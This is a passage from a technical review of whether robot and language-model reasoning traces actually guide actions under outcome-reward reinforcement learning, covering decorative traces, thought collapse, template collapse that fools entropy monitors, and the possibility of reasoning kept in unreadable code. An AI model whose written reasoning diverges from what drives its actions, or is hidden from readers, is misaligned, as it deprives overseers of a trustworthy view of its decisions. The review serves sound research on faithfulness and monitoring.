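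Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought has a predictable effect, that some positive reward is always within reach, and that no reward is negative. They rule out negative rewards because an agent might otherwise think forever to put off a penalty. Under these assumptions, they prove that an optimal policy never thinks. A policy that thinks for k steps before acting earns γᵏ times what it could have earned by acting that way immediately, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, two thoughts would reduce the value by 19%.

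Thinking can still help a policy that is not yet optimal, if the policy acts better after a thought than before it. Let v(s, τ′) be the value of continuing with the current policy from situation s after a thought has changed the thought state to τ′. Policy improvement selects the thought only when γ · v(s, τ′), where γ is the discount factor, exceeds the value of every immediate action. Suppose γ is 0.9, the best immediate action has a value of 0.3, and continuing after the thought has a value of 0.6. Thinking then has a value of 0.54, so training selects it. If practice later raises the value of the immediate action to 0.55 while the value of thinking stays at 0.54, training selects the immediate action instead.

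Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and two thought states. The agent initially walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of improvement, an agent in the bad thought state first thinks, which switches it to the good one, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it thinks first only when the goal is far away, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

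Their results put most of the weight on the policy's starting point. A thought is useful only if it triggers better behavior that the policy already contains. For an agent that learns by trial and error, they show that thinking can make the goal easier to find if

p_c × p₁ > p₀

where p_c is the chance that the agent happens to try the helpful thought, p₁ is its chance of reaching the goal afterward, and p₀ is its chance without the thought. If these are 20%, 30% and 2%, thinking is worthwhile, because 6% is more than 2%. Yu and colleagues found something compatible in their language model: tasks on which the reasoning mattered more before training tended to be those on which it mattered more afterward, with a correlation of 0.40.

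Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet their condition by asking eleven of them to add five four-digit numbers. Putting the running totals into the prompt raised accuracy from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 49% for Llama-2-7b, and every other model also improved. However, the supplied totals were correct and left only one of the four additions to do. The test shows that these models can use good intermediate text, but not how often they would write it themselves.

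Hanna and Corrado also built an example without language. In a grid of 25 squares, an agent could move or output one of three letters that had no effect on the grid. They first trained it to imitate a demonstrator that output A before heading for the bottom right corner and B before heading for the top left. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, which the demonstrator had never set out to do. The agent learned this much faster when it could output letters than when it could only move, and agents without the imitation stage learned nothing. A trained agent output A, went to the first corner, output B and went to the second. The letters served as the agent's thoughts, and they controlled its movements because the imitation stage had tied each letter to a destination.

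Imitation could do the same for a robot if phrases such as "turn the knob" and "open the drawer" came to trigger different movements. In the grid, though, the imitation-trained agent began to learn the task even when it couldn't output letters, apparently because a few moves toward a corner also prompted it to keep going there. DeepThinkVLA has a more direct alternative to its trace, because the instruction it receives names the task and can trigger the right movement by itself. Its reward doesn't shrink as the trace gets longer, so unlike the agent in the corridor, it has no incentive to stop thinking, but it also has no incentive to keep relying on the trace once the instruction alone works equally well. Hanna and Corrado also point out that their model assumes the world doesn't change while the agent thinks, which is a poor assumption for driving.

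### What a faithful trace would have to do

Foutter and colleagues divide the trace of a driving model into three stages: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a maneuver, such as yielding or keeping the lane (z₃). In a faithful policy, they propose, each stage depends only on the one before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Here o is the observation and a is the car's path. The last factor in an ordinary reasoning policy is p(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o). Because this factor includes o, the path can depend directly on the observation, bypassing z₁, z₂ and z₃.

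The intervention that tests mechanistic faithfulness is written do(zₖ = zₖ′), which means replacing the text of stage k with alternative text zₖ′. To pass, everything after stage k must follow from the replacement alone. The text-ignoring policy in the mug example fails because its hand still goes to the object that the image and instruction indicate.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a robot arm. The words "pick up the mug" don't give the mug's position to the nearest centimeter, so the arm needs the image to aim. Under a more realistic standard, the text would determine the next step, and the arm would use the image to carry it out.

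Overwriting traces during training is generally impractical, so Foutter and colleagues look for a condition they can check from the outputs alone. They compare five pairs: observation and description, description and justification, justification and maneuver, maneuver and path, and justification and path. They include the last pair because a car might carry out the stated maneuver in a way that doesn't fit the stated reason. A trace passes only if all five pairs are consistent. If each pair were consistent in 90% of traces, independently of the others, about 59% of traces would pass.

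One proof shows that every trace from a mechanistically faithful policy would pass a consistency check with a perfect judge. Each stage comes from the one before it, so the two should not contradict each other. The proof assumes that words keep their usual meaning inside the policy. If the word "left" reliably produced a right turn, the text would fail the check even though it fully controlled the path.

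A consistency check can catch some unfaithful traces, but passing it doesn't show that a policy uses its reasoning. In the 90 scenes where the text-ignoring policy names the requested object, its trace fits both the image and the movement, even though the movement doesn't depend on the trace. The same limit applies to Pinocchio, the model trained to make these checks automatically.

### Tasks that nobody can do in one pass

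So far the theory shows that outcome rewards allow a policy to write text it doesn't use, though on some tasks this is impossible. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that if a model cannot do a task without reasoning, the reasoning must appear in its text. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for transformers, the type of network inside most language models and VLAs.

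A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps one after another, however long the input is. When it writes a token and reads it back, it gets another pass through all the layers. He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any procedure with a fixed number of successive steps can reach. Suppose someone replaces a model's chain of thought with filler, or with anything else that doesn't depend on what the chain said. The accuracy then falls to the ceiling or below, so

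accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the chain − ceiling

If a model scores 95% on a task where it could score at most 60% without its reasoning chain, erasing the chain must lower its score by at least 35 points. This holds however developers trained the model, because the limit depends on what the network can compute when it runs. If the limit is 97%, erasing the chain might not lower the score at all.

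For some tasks, the highest accuracy possible in a fixed number of steps is known. One such task is to combine a long sequence of operations from a set of 60, where the order matters, and name the single operation with the same overall effect. For long sequences, no fixed number of steps does better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. He et al. trained small transformers that solved this task at every length tested, but accuracy fell to chance when they erased the reasoning chain, including after training with GRPO. On two sets of mathematics problems, where this limit is unknown, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

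Outcome rewards can also produce reasoning of this kind. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a puzzle that lists the links of two chains in scrambled order and gives a starting point. The model must name the end of the chain that contains this point, and the reward depends only on the final answer. They prove that training leads a simplified transformer to follow the chain link by link, even though wandering back and forth along it could earn nearly as much reward. The proof requires that the model start with a slight tendency to move forward and that enough of the puzzles begin near the end of a chain. If every puzzle is long, the model stays almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

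They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on arithmetic puzzles in which some variables depend on others. The model solved 52.9% of new puzzles of difficulty 15 when trained only on that difficulty, 96.2% when trained on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% when the mixture stopped at 10. On a version with a single chain of variables, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain backward and then calculated forward along it.

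These results are the best theoretical reason to expect outcome rewards to make models use their reasoning. They support human oversight less directly because, as He and colleagues note, a chain of thought can be necessary without being faithful or readable. A model could store its intermediate results in a code that people can't read. DeepThinkVLA's KL penalty offers some protection against this by keeping the wording close to traces that imitate ordinary English.

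### Whether robot tasks meet the condition

A DeepThinkVLA trace contains nothing about the scene that the action decoder couldn't get from the image and instruction. Lu, You and colleagues (2026) write in *TacitVLA* that reading such traces "adds computation, not information". The question is then whether the robot needs the extra computation.

Generating sixty tokens of text gives the network sixty more passes in sequence. But in He and colleagues' theory, any fixed number of passes still counts as a limited procedure, so a trace of capped length cannot lift a policy above the ceiling as inputs grow. This result has little bearing on actual robots, whose camera images have a fixed size. Sixty passes might help in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to think they are necessary.

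Lu and colleagues trained a policy that succeeds in 98.5% of attempts on LIBERO without any reasoning. If we loosely apply the idea of a ceiling to whole attempts, the ceiling for policies without reasoning is at least about that high. DeepThinkVLA scores 97.0%, which is below that ceiling, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that it would do worse without its reasoning traces.

Lu and colleagues also tested the bypass directly. They trained three versions of each policy on the same demonstrations. The first never saw reasoning text. The second learned to write traces and could read them when choosing actions. The third, which they call TacitVLA, learned to write the same traces, but the part of the network that produces actions could not read the current trace. For LIBERO, they used the traces Yin and colleagues had made for DeepThinkVLA.

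| Test | No reasoning | Actions can read the trace | Actions cannot read the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, success | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| LIBERO-Plus, success | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Driving in AlpaSim, scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Press Button, success | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

On LIBERO-Plus and in driving, learning to write traces improved the policy by five to six points, but reading them added almost nothing. Lu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from what the network learns about scenes while it practices writing. A gain from training on reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the actions depend on the text. Since TacitVLA doesn't need to write anything on these tasks, it responds in 147 milliseconds on LIBERO, compared with 495 for the version that reads its trace. All three versions learned by imitation alone, so the experiment doesn't show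 how reinforcement learning would have changed the version that could read its traces.

VLAs may use their reasoning more on harder tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that language models bypass their written reasoning on easy problems and depend on it closely as problems approach the limit of what they can solve. Standard LIBERO tasks are probably fairly easy for current VLAs. Contact-heavy or unfamiliar tasks are closer to the limit, but they may be hard because the arm is difficult to control, and more written reasoning may not help with that.

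The clearest exception is memory. In Press Button, a simulated task, the robot must track how many times it has pressed the button, which the current camera image doesn't show. Lu and colleagues let the two reasoning versions keep a written list of completed steps, and success rose from 7.7% without reasoning to over 73%. The version without reasoning lacked both the list and the training on text, so the comparison combines their effects, but only the list recorded the count. Even here, the actions didn't depend on the sentence the policy was currently writing, because TacitVLA read only the earlier entries and wrote the next one while the arm was already moving. DeepThinkVLA starts each trace afresh and keeps no such list, so its text cannot serve as memory.

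## Training comparisons that test whether the reward makes reasoning matter

A policy trained on task success may use its reasoning or ignore it. To find out which, researchers can train versions with and without reasoning traces, and with and without the success reward, and compare how often each completes its tasks. Yin and colleagues did much of this for DeepThinkVLA. They conclude that SFT produces decorative text and that the reward turns it into reasoning that guides the robot, but some of their scores are evidence against this.

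### The case for the reward

Yin and colleagues trained a control model with the same action decoder and reinforcement learning as DeepThinkVLA, but without reasoning traces in its training data or its output. On LIBERO, the control succeeded in 92.7% of attempts after SFT and 93.8% after reinforcement learning. DeepThinkVLA reached 97.0% after reinforcement learning. The decoder and the reward can't explain this gap of 3.2 percentage points, because both models had them. The gap was widest on LIBERO-Goal (4.6 points) and LIBERO-Long (6.0 points).

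Yin and colleagues then changed the joint limits of the simulated arm, so it had to carry out familiar plans with unfamiliar movements. The success rate of plain π0-FAST, which writes no traces, fell by 31.6 points. DeepThinkVLA's fell by 32.0 points after SFT but only 24.4 after reinforcement learning. Because the SFT model's success rate fell about as much as that of a model without traces, they call its text "fake reasoning". They also masked the traces of the model trained by reinforcement learning, replacing the reasoning tokens with placeholders. The drop in its success rate grew from 24.4 to 27.7 points, which they take as evidence that reinforcement learning had connected the text to the movements.

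With the normal joint limits, masking the traces made little difference. DeepThinkVLA scored 96.8% with its own traces, 96.5% with masked traces and 85.1% with random text in their place. Yin and colleagues base their view that the policy follows its trace but can do without one on these figures. They also describe an attempt in which the robot dropped the butter, wrote that the butter had to go into the basket, and picked it up again. After missing a grasp, π0-FAST kept repeating the same motion.

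On LIBERO-Plus, reinforcement learning barely changed the model's score, which was 79.0% before and 79.1% after. The score for each of the seven kinds of change moved by less than one point. The 79.0% that Yin and colleagues highlight, 17.4 points above π0-FAST, is therefore the SFT model's score. They narrow their claim accordingly. Reasoning needs reinforcement learning to be useful, they say, when a change such as new joint limits forces the arm to carry out the same plan differently, but not when a change such as a new camera angle leaves the plan and the required movements much the same.

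### The same scores, rearranged

If the reward makes traces matter, traces should help more after reinforcement learning than before it. Checking this also requires the score of DeepThinkVLA with traces after SFT alone. Yin and colleagues report this score separately from the control.

| LIBERO success | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
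| Without traces | 92.7% | 93.8% | +1.1 |
| With traces | 96.8% | 97.0% | +0.2 |
| Gain from traces | +4.1 | +3.2 | |

Traces already added 4.1 points before the model had received any reward for success, and they added slightly less afterward. This may be partly because a model at 96.8% can gain at most 3.2 points. On LIBERO-Long, where there was more room to improve, reinforcement learning added 2.0 points with traces (from 94.2% to 96.2%) and 2.4 points without them (from 87.8% to 90.2%).

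The test with changed joint limits has no such ceiling, and Yin and colleagues masked the traces of both models in it.

| Success with changed joint limits | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads its own trace | 64.8% | 72.6% | +7.8 |
| Trace masked | 60.5% | 68.8% | +8.3 |
| Cost of masking | 4.3 | 3.8 | |

Reinforcement learning improved the policy by about eight points whether or not the policy could read a reasoning trace. Yin and colleagues point out that masking the trace hurt the model after reinforcement learning, but masking had hurt the SFT model slightly more. By their test, the SFT model's reasoning wasn't fake, and the reward did not make the trace more important.

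These figures are too imprecise to rule out a modest change in either direction. Yin and colleagues ran 50 attempts on each of LIBERO's 40 tasks. If they did the same with the changed joint limits, the difference between 4.3 and 3.8 has a margin of error of about four points either way from chance alone. The results also differ across the four suites. The loss from masking fell from 8.2 points to 2.8 on LIBERO-Long but rose by 0.6 to 1.6 points on the other three. The eight-point improvement, however, is too large to be chance variation between attempts.

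π0-FAST and the SFT model both lost about 32 points on average, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes mainly from opposite differences cancelling out. π0-FAST lost 57.4 points on LIBERO-Goal and 16.6 on LIBERO-Long, while the SFT model lost 42.6 and 37.8. π0-FAST also decodes its movements differently, and its LIBERO-Long success rate had less room to fall because it was initially only 60.2%. The control without traces would have been a fairer comparison, but Yin and colleagues give no results for it with the changed limits.

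Random text lowered success most on LIBERO-Goal, from 96.8% to 60.2%. The other suites lost between 1.2 and 6.4 points. LIBERO-Goal depends most on language, so bad text seems able to divert the arm from the instructed task. This is good evidence that the action decoder uses the trace, but poor evidence that the reward is responsible, because it isn't clear which model produced the result. In this comparison, the scores Yin and colleagues list for intact traces match the SFT model's on every suite, while those for masked traces match the scores of the model trained by reinforcement learning. If the random text went into the SFT model, imitation alone had already made the movements sensitive to the text. If it went into the other model, there is no SFT result to compare it with.

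Random text is also unlike anything the policy was trained on, so it may disrupt the network in ways that an ordinary wrong sentence would not. A later section describes the more plausible edits that Trinh and colleagues made to DeepThinkVLA's traces.

On RoboTwin 2.0, the two-arm benchmark, success rose from 52.5% after SFT to 59.3% after reinforcement learning, which Yin and colleagues cite as further support. But the gain was smallest on long tasks, where planning in words should help most (3.5 points, against 7.5 on short tasks and 9.5 on medium ones). Success rose from 76% to 77% at arranging colored blocks in a given order, and by 19 points at moving a can to a pot. This looks more like better movement than better reasoning, but it is hard to be sure without a masked run or a control on this benchmark.

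Wang and colleagues say that GRPO performs "causal alignment" in their model, VLA-Thinker, too. Their evidence is that GRPO without SFT first reached only 88.2% on LIBERO, compared with 97.5% for SFT followed by GRPO. That is a good argument for SFT, but to show that GRPO made the text matter, they would have needed to apply it to a version of the model without text.

Several of Yin and colleagues' findings still hold. Training with traces made their policy better on LIBERO, and reading a trace added about four points when the joint limits changed. Reinforcement learning made the policy considerably more robust to that change. But the figures don't support the claim that the reward made the reasoning work. Practice more likely explains the eight points. During reinforcement learning, the policy encounters the results of its own mistakes and near misses, which successful demonstrations rarely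 contain, and it can learn to recover from them through its action tokens alone.

Success rates are a poor guide to whether the reward makes reasoning matter in language models as well. Across their 40 puzzle tasks, Yu and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much reinforcement learning improved accuracy and how much it raised the causal importance of the reasoning (rank correlation 0.17).

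### Traces as a training signal

Unlike DeepThinkVLA, the control without traces cannot read a trace when it acts and never learned to write one. Not having learned to write traces may matter more, as Lu and colleagues concluded from their experiment with TacitVLA. To write that the knob is on the right, the network has to represent where the knob is, and the part that chooses movements can use that representation without reading the sentence. If this explanation is right, traces help mainly by giving the network more to learn from during training.

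DeepThinkVLA's scores fit this well. After supervised fine-tuning, it succeeded in 96.8% of LIBERO attempts with its traces and 96.4% with the traces masked, while a version never trained on traces succeeded in 92.7%. About nine tenths of the gain from training on traces therefore remained when the policy had no trace to read. After reinforcement learning, the three scores were 97.0%, 96.5% and 93.8%, so more than four fifths of the gain remained.

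In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built ERA, had already designed training methods to isolate each of three possible reasons why traces help. Writing traces might improve the network's representations, it might make the movements easier to learn by breaking the problem into steps, or the extra tokens might give the network more computation.

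Reasoning dropout trains the policy on traces followed by actions, as usual, but deletes a random number of the reasoning steps from each example, from none to all of them. The policy thus learns to act after a full trace, part of one or none, and can skip the text at test time. Another method trains the policy first only to write traces and then only to act. In a third, called scaffolding, the policy reads traces during training but never has to produce them. Another variant replaces the trace with 100 to 300 meaningless filler tokens.

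They tested a one-billion-parameter model on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. Each policy's score is an average over 13,500 attempts across standard scenes, scenes with objects in new positions, and scenes that also contain distracting objects.

| Training method | Text at test time | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | None | 67.4% |
| Traces before actions | Full trace | 76.6% |
| Reasoning dropout | None | 76.4% |
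| Traces first, actions afterward | None | 72.8% |
| Scaffolding | None | 70.3% |
| Traces and actions in separate examples | None | 69.3% |
| Filler tokens | Filler | 63.4–63.9% |

Reasoning dropout kept almost the whole benefit of traces without writing any. Scaffolding differs from it in only one way, which is that the policy isn't trained to predict the text, and it did about six points worse. Filler made the policy worse than no text at all, so extra tokens alone don't account for the benefit. (Filler is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, since it doesn't give the network the extra passes in sequence that written text does.)

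The policy trained on traces and actions in separate examples also learned to write traces, but it gained only 1.9 points over training on actions alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that it learned the two skills with largely separate parts of the network. Adding reasoning text to the training data is apparently not enough, because the network also has to use what it learned from that text when it produces movements.

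Chen and colleagues got a different result on a physical arm, using a larger model with seven billion parameters and tasks such as putting a mushroom in a pot. A policy trained on actions alone succeeded 50.5% of the time, while one that wrote full traces succeeded 77.5% of the time. A policy trained with reasoning dropout, which wrote no text at test time, reached 60.4%, and one trained on traces first and actions afterward reached 69.4%. Writing the trace raised success by 17 points compared with leaving it out. Without text, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues think that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for a policy to memorize what its traces would contain, whereas the physical tasks are more varied.

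Two details limit how far this result applies to DeepThinkVLA. First, the traces included coordinates for the objects and the gripper, which are more useful for aiming than a sentence about the next step. Second, the dropout on the physical arm was accidental. Chen and colleagues reused an existing policy, which could act without text because many of its training examples lacked annotations. A policy deliberately trained to work without text might have lost less.

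### Reasoning dropout on a larger scale

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) applies reasoning dropout to 978,743 recorded robot trajectories, or about 2,600 hours. The resulting model, ERVLA, combines a four-billion-parameter vision-language model with a separate network that generates the movements. During training, each example has a one-half probability of including its reasoning trace. Otherwise, a marker signals that the model should act without one. The benchmark scores come from runs in which ERVLA did not have to write any text.

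ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of LIBERO-Plus attempts, and a version trained without reasoning traces succeeded in 70.8%. On VLABench, a harder benchmark that tests common sense and indirect instructions, the figures were 53.2% and 40.9%. Training on traces therefore raised success by 16 points on the first benchmark and 12 on the second, even though ERVLA didn't write traces at test time. The comparisons don't include a run in which it did, so they don't show whether that would have helped further.

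The same work also tested which kinds of text help, using a simpler model that wrote its reasoning and then its actions one token at a time. Without reasoning, it succeeded in 19.0% of VLABench attempts. Adding only a goal, a plan, the current subtask or an explanation lowered success by about one percentage point. Adding a description of the coming movement, such as "move left 4 cm", raised it by 4.1 points, and adding the gripper's future path across the image raised it by 4.8. Adding all the types of text together raised it by 8.2. DeepThinkVLA's traces consist mostly of object locations and next steps, so they are closer to the types of text that had little effect here.

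*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* also gives a reason not to want movements to depend on text. Large datasets need automatic annotations, which contain mistakes. When the simpler model first trained on a large real-robot dataset whose traces contained unreliable object positions, its later success on VLABench fell by 6.1 points, compared with only 1.0 with reasoning dropout. A policy that has learned to act without its text is less affected by errors in that text, but for the same reason, a person who corrects the text may have less influence over the policy.

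Lu and colleagues object that the comparison by Chen and colleagues also changes the mixture of training examples, and that the one behind ERVLA also changes how the model decodes its actions. Their own experiment held both fixed. For imitation learning on these benchmarks, it is the cleanest evidence that training on reasoning matters more than having the model read its reasoning before it acts.

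Other designs support the same conclusion. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) trains a policy to reason in internal tokens. The policy did best with reasoning on, but even with it off at test time, it succeeded in 61.4% of attempts on SimplerEnv, compared with 55.2% for a policy never trained on reasoning. In *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026), the policy never writes anything. During training, an added component pushes the network's representation of each action toward a numerical encoding of a sentence about the current phase of the task. Developers remove the component after training. *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) trains one model that can either act directly or write its thoughts first, so users can choose speed or readable text.

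### Where writing at test time still helps

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *R^3*, report the opposite result for a different kind of system. A vision-language model reasons in free text and then issues a short instruction, such as "push the blue cube to the green star", which a second, fixed policy carries out. On long tabletop block-arranging tasks, reasoning at test time improved generalization more than using the same kind of text only as a training signal.

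The design may explain much of the difference. The second policy sees the table but isn't given the overall goal, such as arranging three blocks in a V-shape. It can learn what to do next only from the first model's instruction, which closes part of the bypass in DeepThinkVLA. The first model could still choose that instruction without using the reasoning before it. Wu and colleagues also picked tasks that take many steps and in which a single image isn't enough to determine what to do, because they expect training to discard reasoning on easier tasks.

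But their result doesn't support outcome rewards, because they didn't reward task success. They decided against it because a failed attempt could be due to poor reasoning, an ambiguous instruction or a second policy that didn't follow the instruction. Instead, they had another model judge each instruction against an expert's and check whether the reasoning explained it.

The policies in ERVLA and in the studies by Chen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues were all trained by imitation. Their results account well for the four points that traces added on LIBERO before reinforcement learning, but they can't show what a success reward would do afterward. A direct test would give the same reinforcement learning to two versions of DeepThinkVLA, one that can use the trace when choosing actions and one that can't. If the reward makes the trace matter, the first version should come to outperform the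 second, most of all when the joint limits change.

### Why success rates cannot establish faithfulness

Even that experiment would show whether the traces are functional, but not whether they are faithful. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) makes the general point that comparing accuracy with and without traces cannot show where a policy forms its decision.

The drop in success rate when a robot's reasoning trace is masked does not by itself show whether the trace is faithful, meaning that its content guides the robot's actions. Suppose a robot told to open the drawer writes "open the drawer" and opens it. With the trace masked, it still opens the drawer because the instruction is enough, so its success rate doesn't change. Yet the robot may have been following the trace closely when it was present, and might have gone to the cabinet door if the trace had named the door. A large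 drop can also occur with an unfaithful trace, because the policy may need some text in that position to work normally even if the text's meaning has little effect on its actions.

Swapping words in the trace, as in the example of the mug and the can, would tell these cases apart. A reward for accurate paths increased the agreement between words and movements in one driving model, but measuring that agreement would not distinguish the cases. Yin and colleagues acknowledge the limit, describing their causal analysis as functional rather than mechanistic and leaving the internal mechanism to future work.

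## Training runs in which reasoning decayed while success rose

A model's success rate can rise while its reasoning gets worse. Several groups have tracked reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, mostly in language models and in vision-language models that answer questions or choose actions in words. Some traces stopped depending on the situation, and others stopped affecting the answer or even contradicted it. In the most severe case, the success rate didn't rise.

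### Thought collapse in a card game

In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to play 24 points. The game shows four playing cards, and the player builds a formula that uses each card once and equals 24, adding one number or symbol per step. The model gained 10 points for a correct formula and lost 1 point for an incorrect formula and for each illegal move, such as using a number that isn't on the cards. It wrote a thought before each move, but the reward depended only on the moves. The researchers used Zhai and colleagues' version of PPO, which gives the thought less weight than the action.

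As training went on, the model wrote nearly the same thought for different cards and formulas. In one example game, it reached the formula "(10-" and then made seven illegal moves in a row. An illegal move leaves the game unchanged, so the model saw the same cards each time, yet it kept listing different ones in its thoughts. In one thought, it wrote that (10 − 8) × (5 + 6) equals 24, when it equals 22.

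Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. They describe it as rapid but don't say when it began within the 15,000 training steps. Neither doubling the number of steps nor using a model with 13 billion parameters fixed it.

The model won 3.0% of games after SFT and 2.5% after reinforcement learning. But its average total reward rose from −15.3 to −12.95, equivalent to about two fewer penalties per game. The model apparently learned to avoid some illegal moves without learning to win.

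The same thing happened in ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks. The model sees a camera image and a list of its past actions, then chooses a written command such as "open drawer 1". In one example, where it had to put a keychain in a safe, it repeatedly wrote that the image contained no useful information and chose "look" in eight of ten steps. Average success was 6% after SFT and peaked at 4% during reinforcement learning.

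Three easier games showed little sign of collapse. The outcome reward raised success from 59.5% to 90.5% in a game of moving a number toward a target, and from 25.5% to 40.1% in blackjack. Wei and colleagues attribute collapse to the lack of any reward for the thoughts. The easier games also lacked such a reward, so the difficulty of the task must matter too. When 97 of every 100 games end in failure, training has very few successes to reinforce.

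### A corrector that rewrites the thoughts

Their remedy, Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), adds a second model, GPT-4o, as a corrector. At every step of the card game, the corrector receives the image and the thought, and checks whether the thought names the right cards, whether its formula can reach 24 and whether the chosen move leads toward that formula. If something is wrong, it writes a corrected thought. It can also call a program that lists every valid formula for the cards.

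The policy then trains on two losses at once:

Loss = L_PPO(moves) + L_SFT(corrected thoughts)

The first part reinforces moves that earn reward, and the second trains the policy to imitate the corrected thoughts. The training process samples from all the corrections collected so far, because progress slowed when it used only recent ones.

| Success | 24 points | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 3.0% | 6% |
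| Outcome reward only | 2.5% | 4% |
| Corrected thoughts only | 11.0% | |
| Outcome reward and corrected thoughts | 17.5% | 17% |

The corrector won only 13.5% of card games when it played alone with access to the program, so the policy outperformed it. The method needs one corrector call per step, or about 15,000 calls for the card game and 5,000 for ALFWorld, and about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. The corrections also have to continue throughout training, because the thoughts began to lose coherence again when Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the corrections' weight. Success didn't improve when the corrector lacked the program, or when a model scored the thoughts instead of rewriting them.

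These gains don't show that the thoughts came to control the moves. A corrected thought names the next symbol in a formula that a program has verified, so the policy receives part of the solution as well as better reasoning. Lu and colleagues' experiment with TacitVLA showed that learning to write good text can improve a policy even if it never uses that text to choose its actions.

### Varied text that ignores the situation

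Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, to check that reasoning stays healthy during training. *RAGEN-2*, the second study from the RAGEN project on language-model agents, shows why this can fail. Let X be the situation and Z the trace. The total variety of the traces, H(Z), has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how much the traces vary when the situation stays the same. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much can be inferred from a trace about the situation that produced it.

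Suppose a robot has four equally likely tasks and eight possible traces:

| How the policy chooses its trace | H(Z) | I(X; Z) | H(Z \| X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight at random, whatever the task | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| One of two traces specific to the task | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| One fixed trace for each task | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

A monitor that tracks H(Z | X) would rate the first policy the healthiest, although its text is unrelated to the task. *RAGEN-2* calls this template collapse. The third policy always writes the same words for a given task, but those words still identify the task. The study calls this compressed reasoning.

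To detect template collapse, *RAGEN-2* uses the model itself to calculate how probable each reasoning trace is under every task in a batch. If the reasoning depends on the task, a trace should be most probable under the task that produced it. With 64 tasks, a model whose traces ignore the task would pass this test only 1.56% of the time. One continuous version of the measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while entropy had a slightly negative one, between −0.11 and −0.14.

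Measurements in the study support the earlier explanation that regularization dominates the updates when attempts earn nearly equal rewards. The reward's part of each update grew with the variation in rewards, while the regularization part stayed flat. The proposed remedy is to skip tasks whose rewards vary little. In tests on planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding, this made reasoning depend more on the task and improved performance.

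This rule would probably exclude most of DeepThinkVLA's all-successful LIBERO groups, but the KL penalty there may do less damage than the theory suggests. The penalty pulls each trace toward what the SFT model would have generated for the same image and instruction. If those SFT traces differ from scene to scene, the penalty helps preserve the differences.

The detection test compares reasoning traces with situations and ignores the actions, so a policy that always names the right object would pass even if it never used the name to choose an action.

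### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues made the broadest measurement of this kind, on the 40 puzzle tasks described earlier. One of their two metrics was causal importance, the measure based on cutting the trace short. If the trace has T tokens and pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k of them, then

Causal importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the probabilities are equal, to 1, when one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

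Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after a four-token trace. If the probability was 0.9 after every token, each term is zero and so is the causal importance. If the probabilities after the four tokens were instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the terms are 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, and the causal importance is 0.30.

Sufficiency measures whether an outside reader can recover the answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues delete any explicit statement of the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, the verifier, once with the question and once without it:

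Sufficiency = 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times, otherwise 0

One of their puzzles is to solve 91a + 101 = 2103 for a. The trace "Subtract 101 from 2103 to get 2002, then divide by 91" scores 1 because a verifier can work out 22 without seeing the equation. The trace "Isolate the variable using the usual steps" scores 0 because the verifier can answer only when it has the equation.

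Training with an outcome reward lowered sufficiency on 17 tasks and causal importance on 19. Unlike causal importance, sufficiency tended to rise more where accuracy improved more (correlation 0.57). But both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, and sufficiency usually fell where the improvement was smaller.

The worst traces were nearly empty. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, a Llama model ended training with the trace "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

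On tasks where both metrics ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished about 5 points behind the one trained to answer directly, but it finished 18 points ahead on the other tasks.

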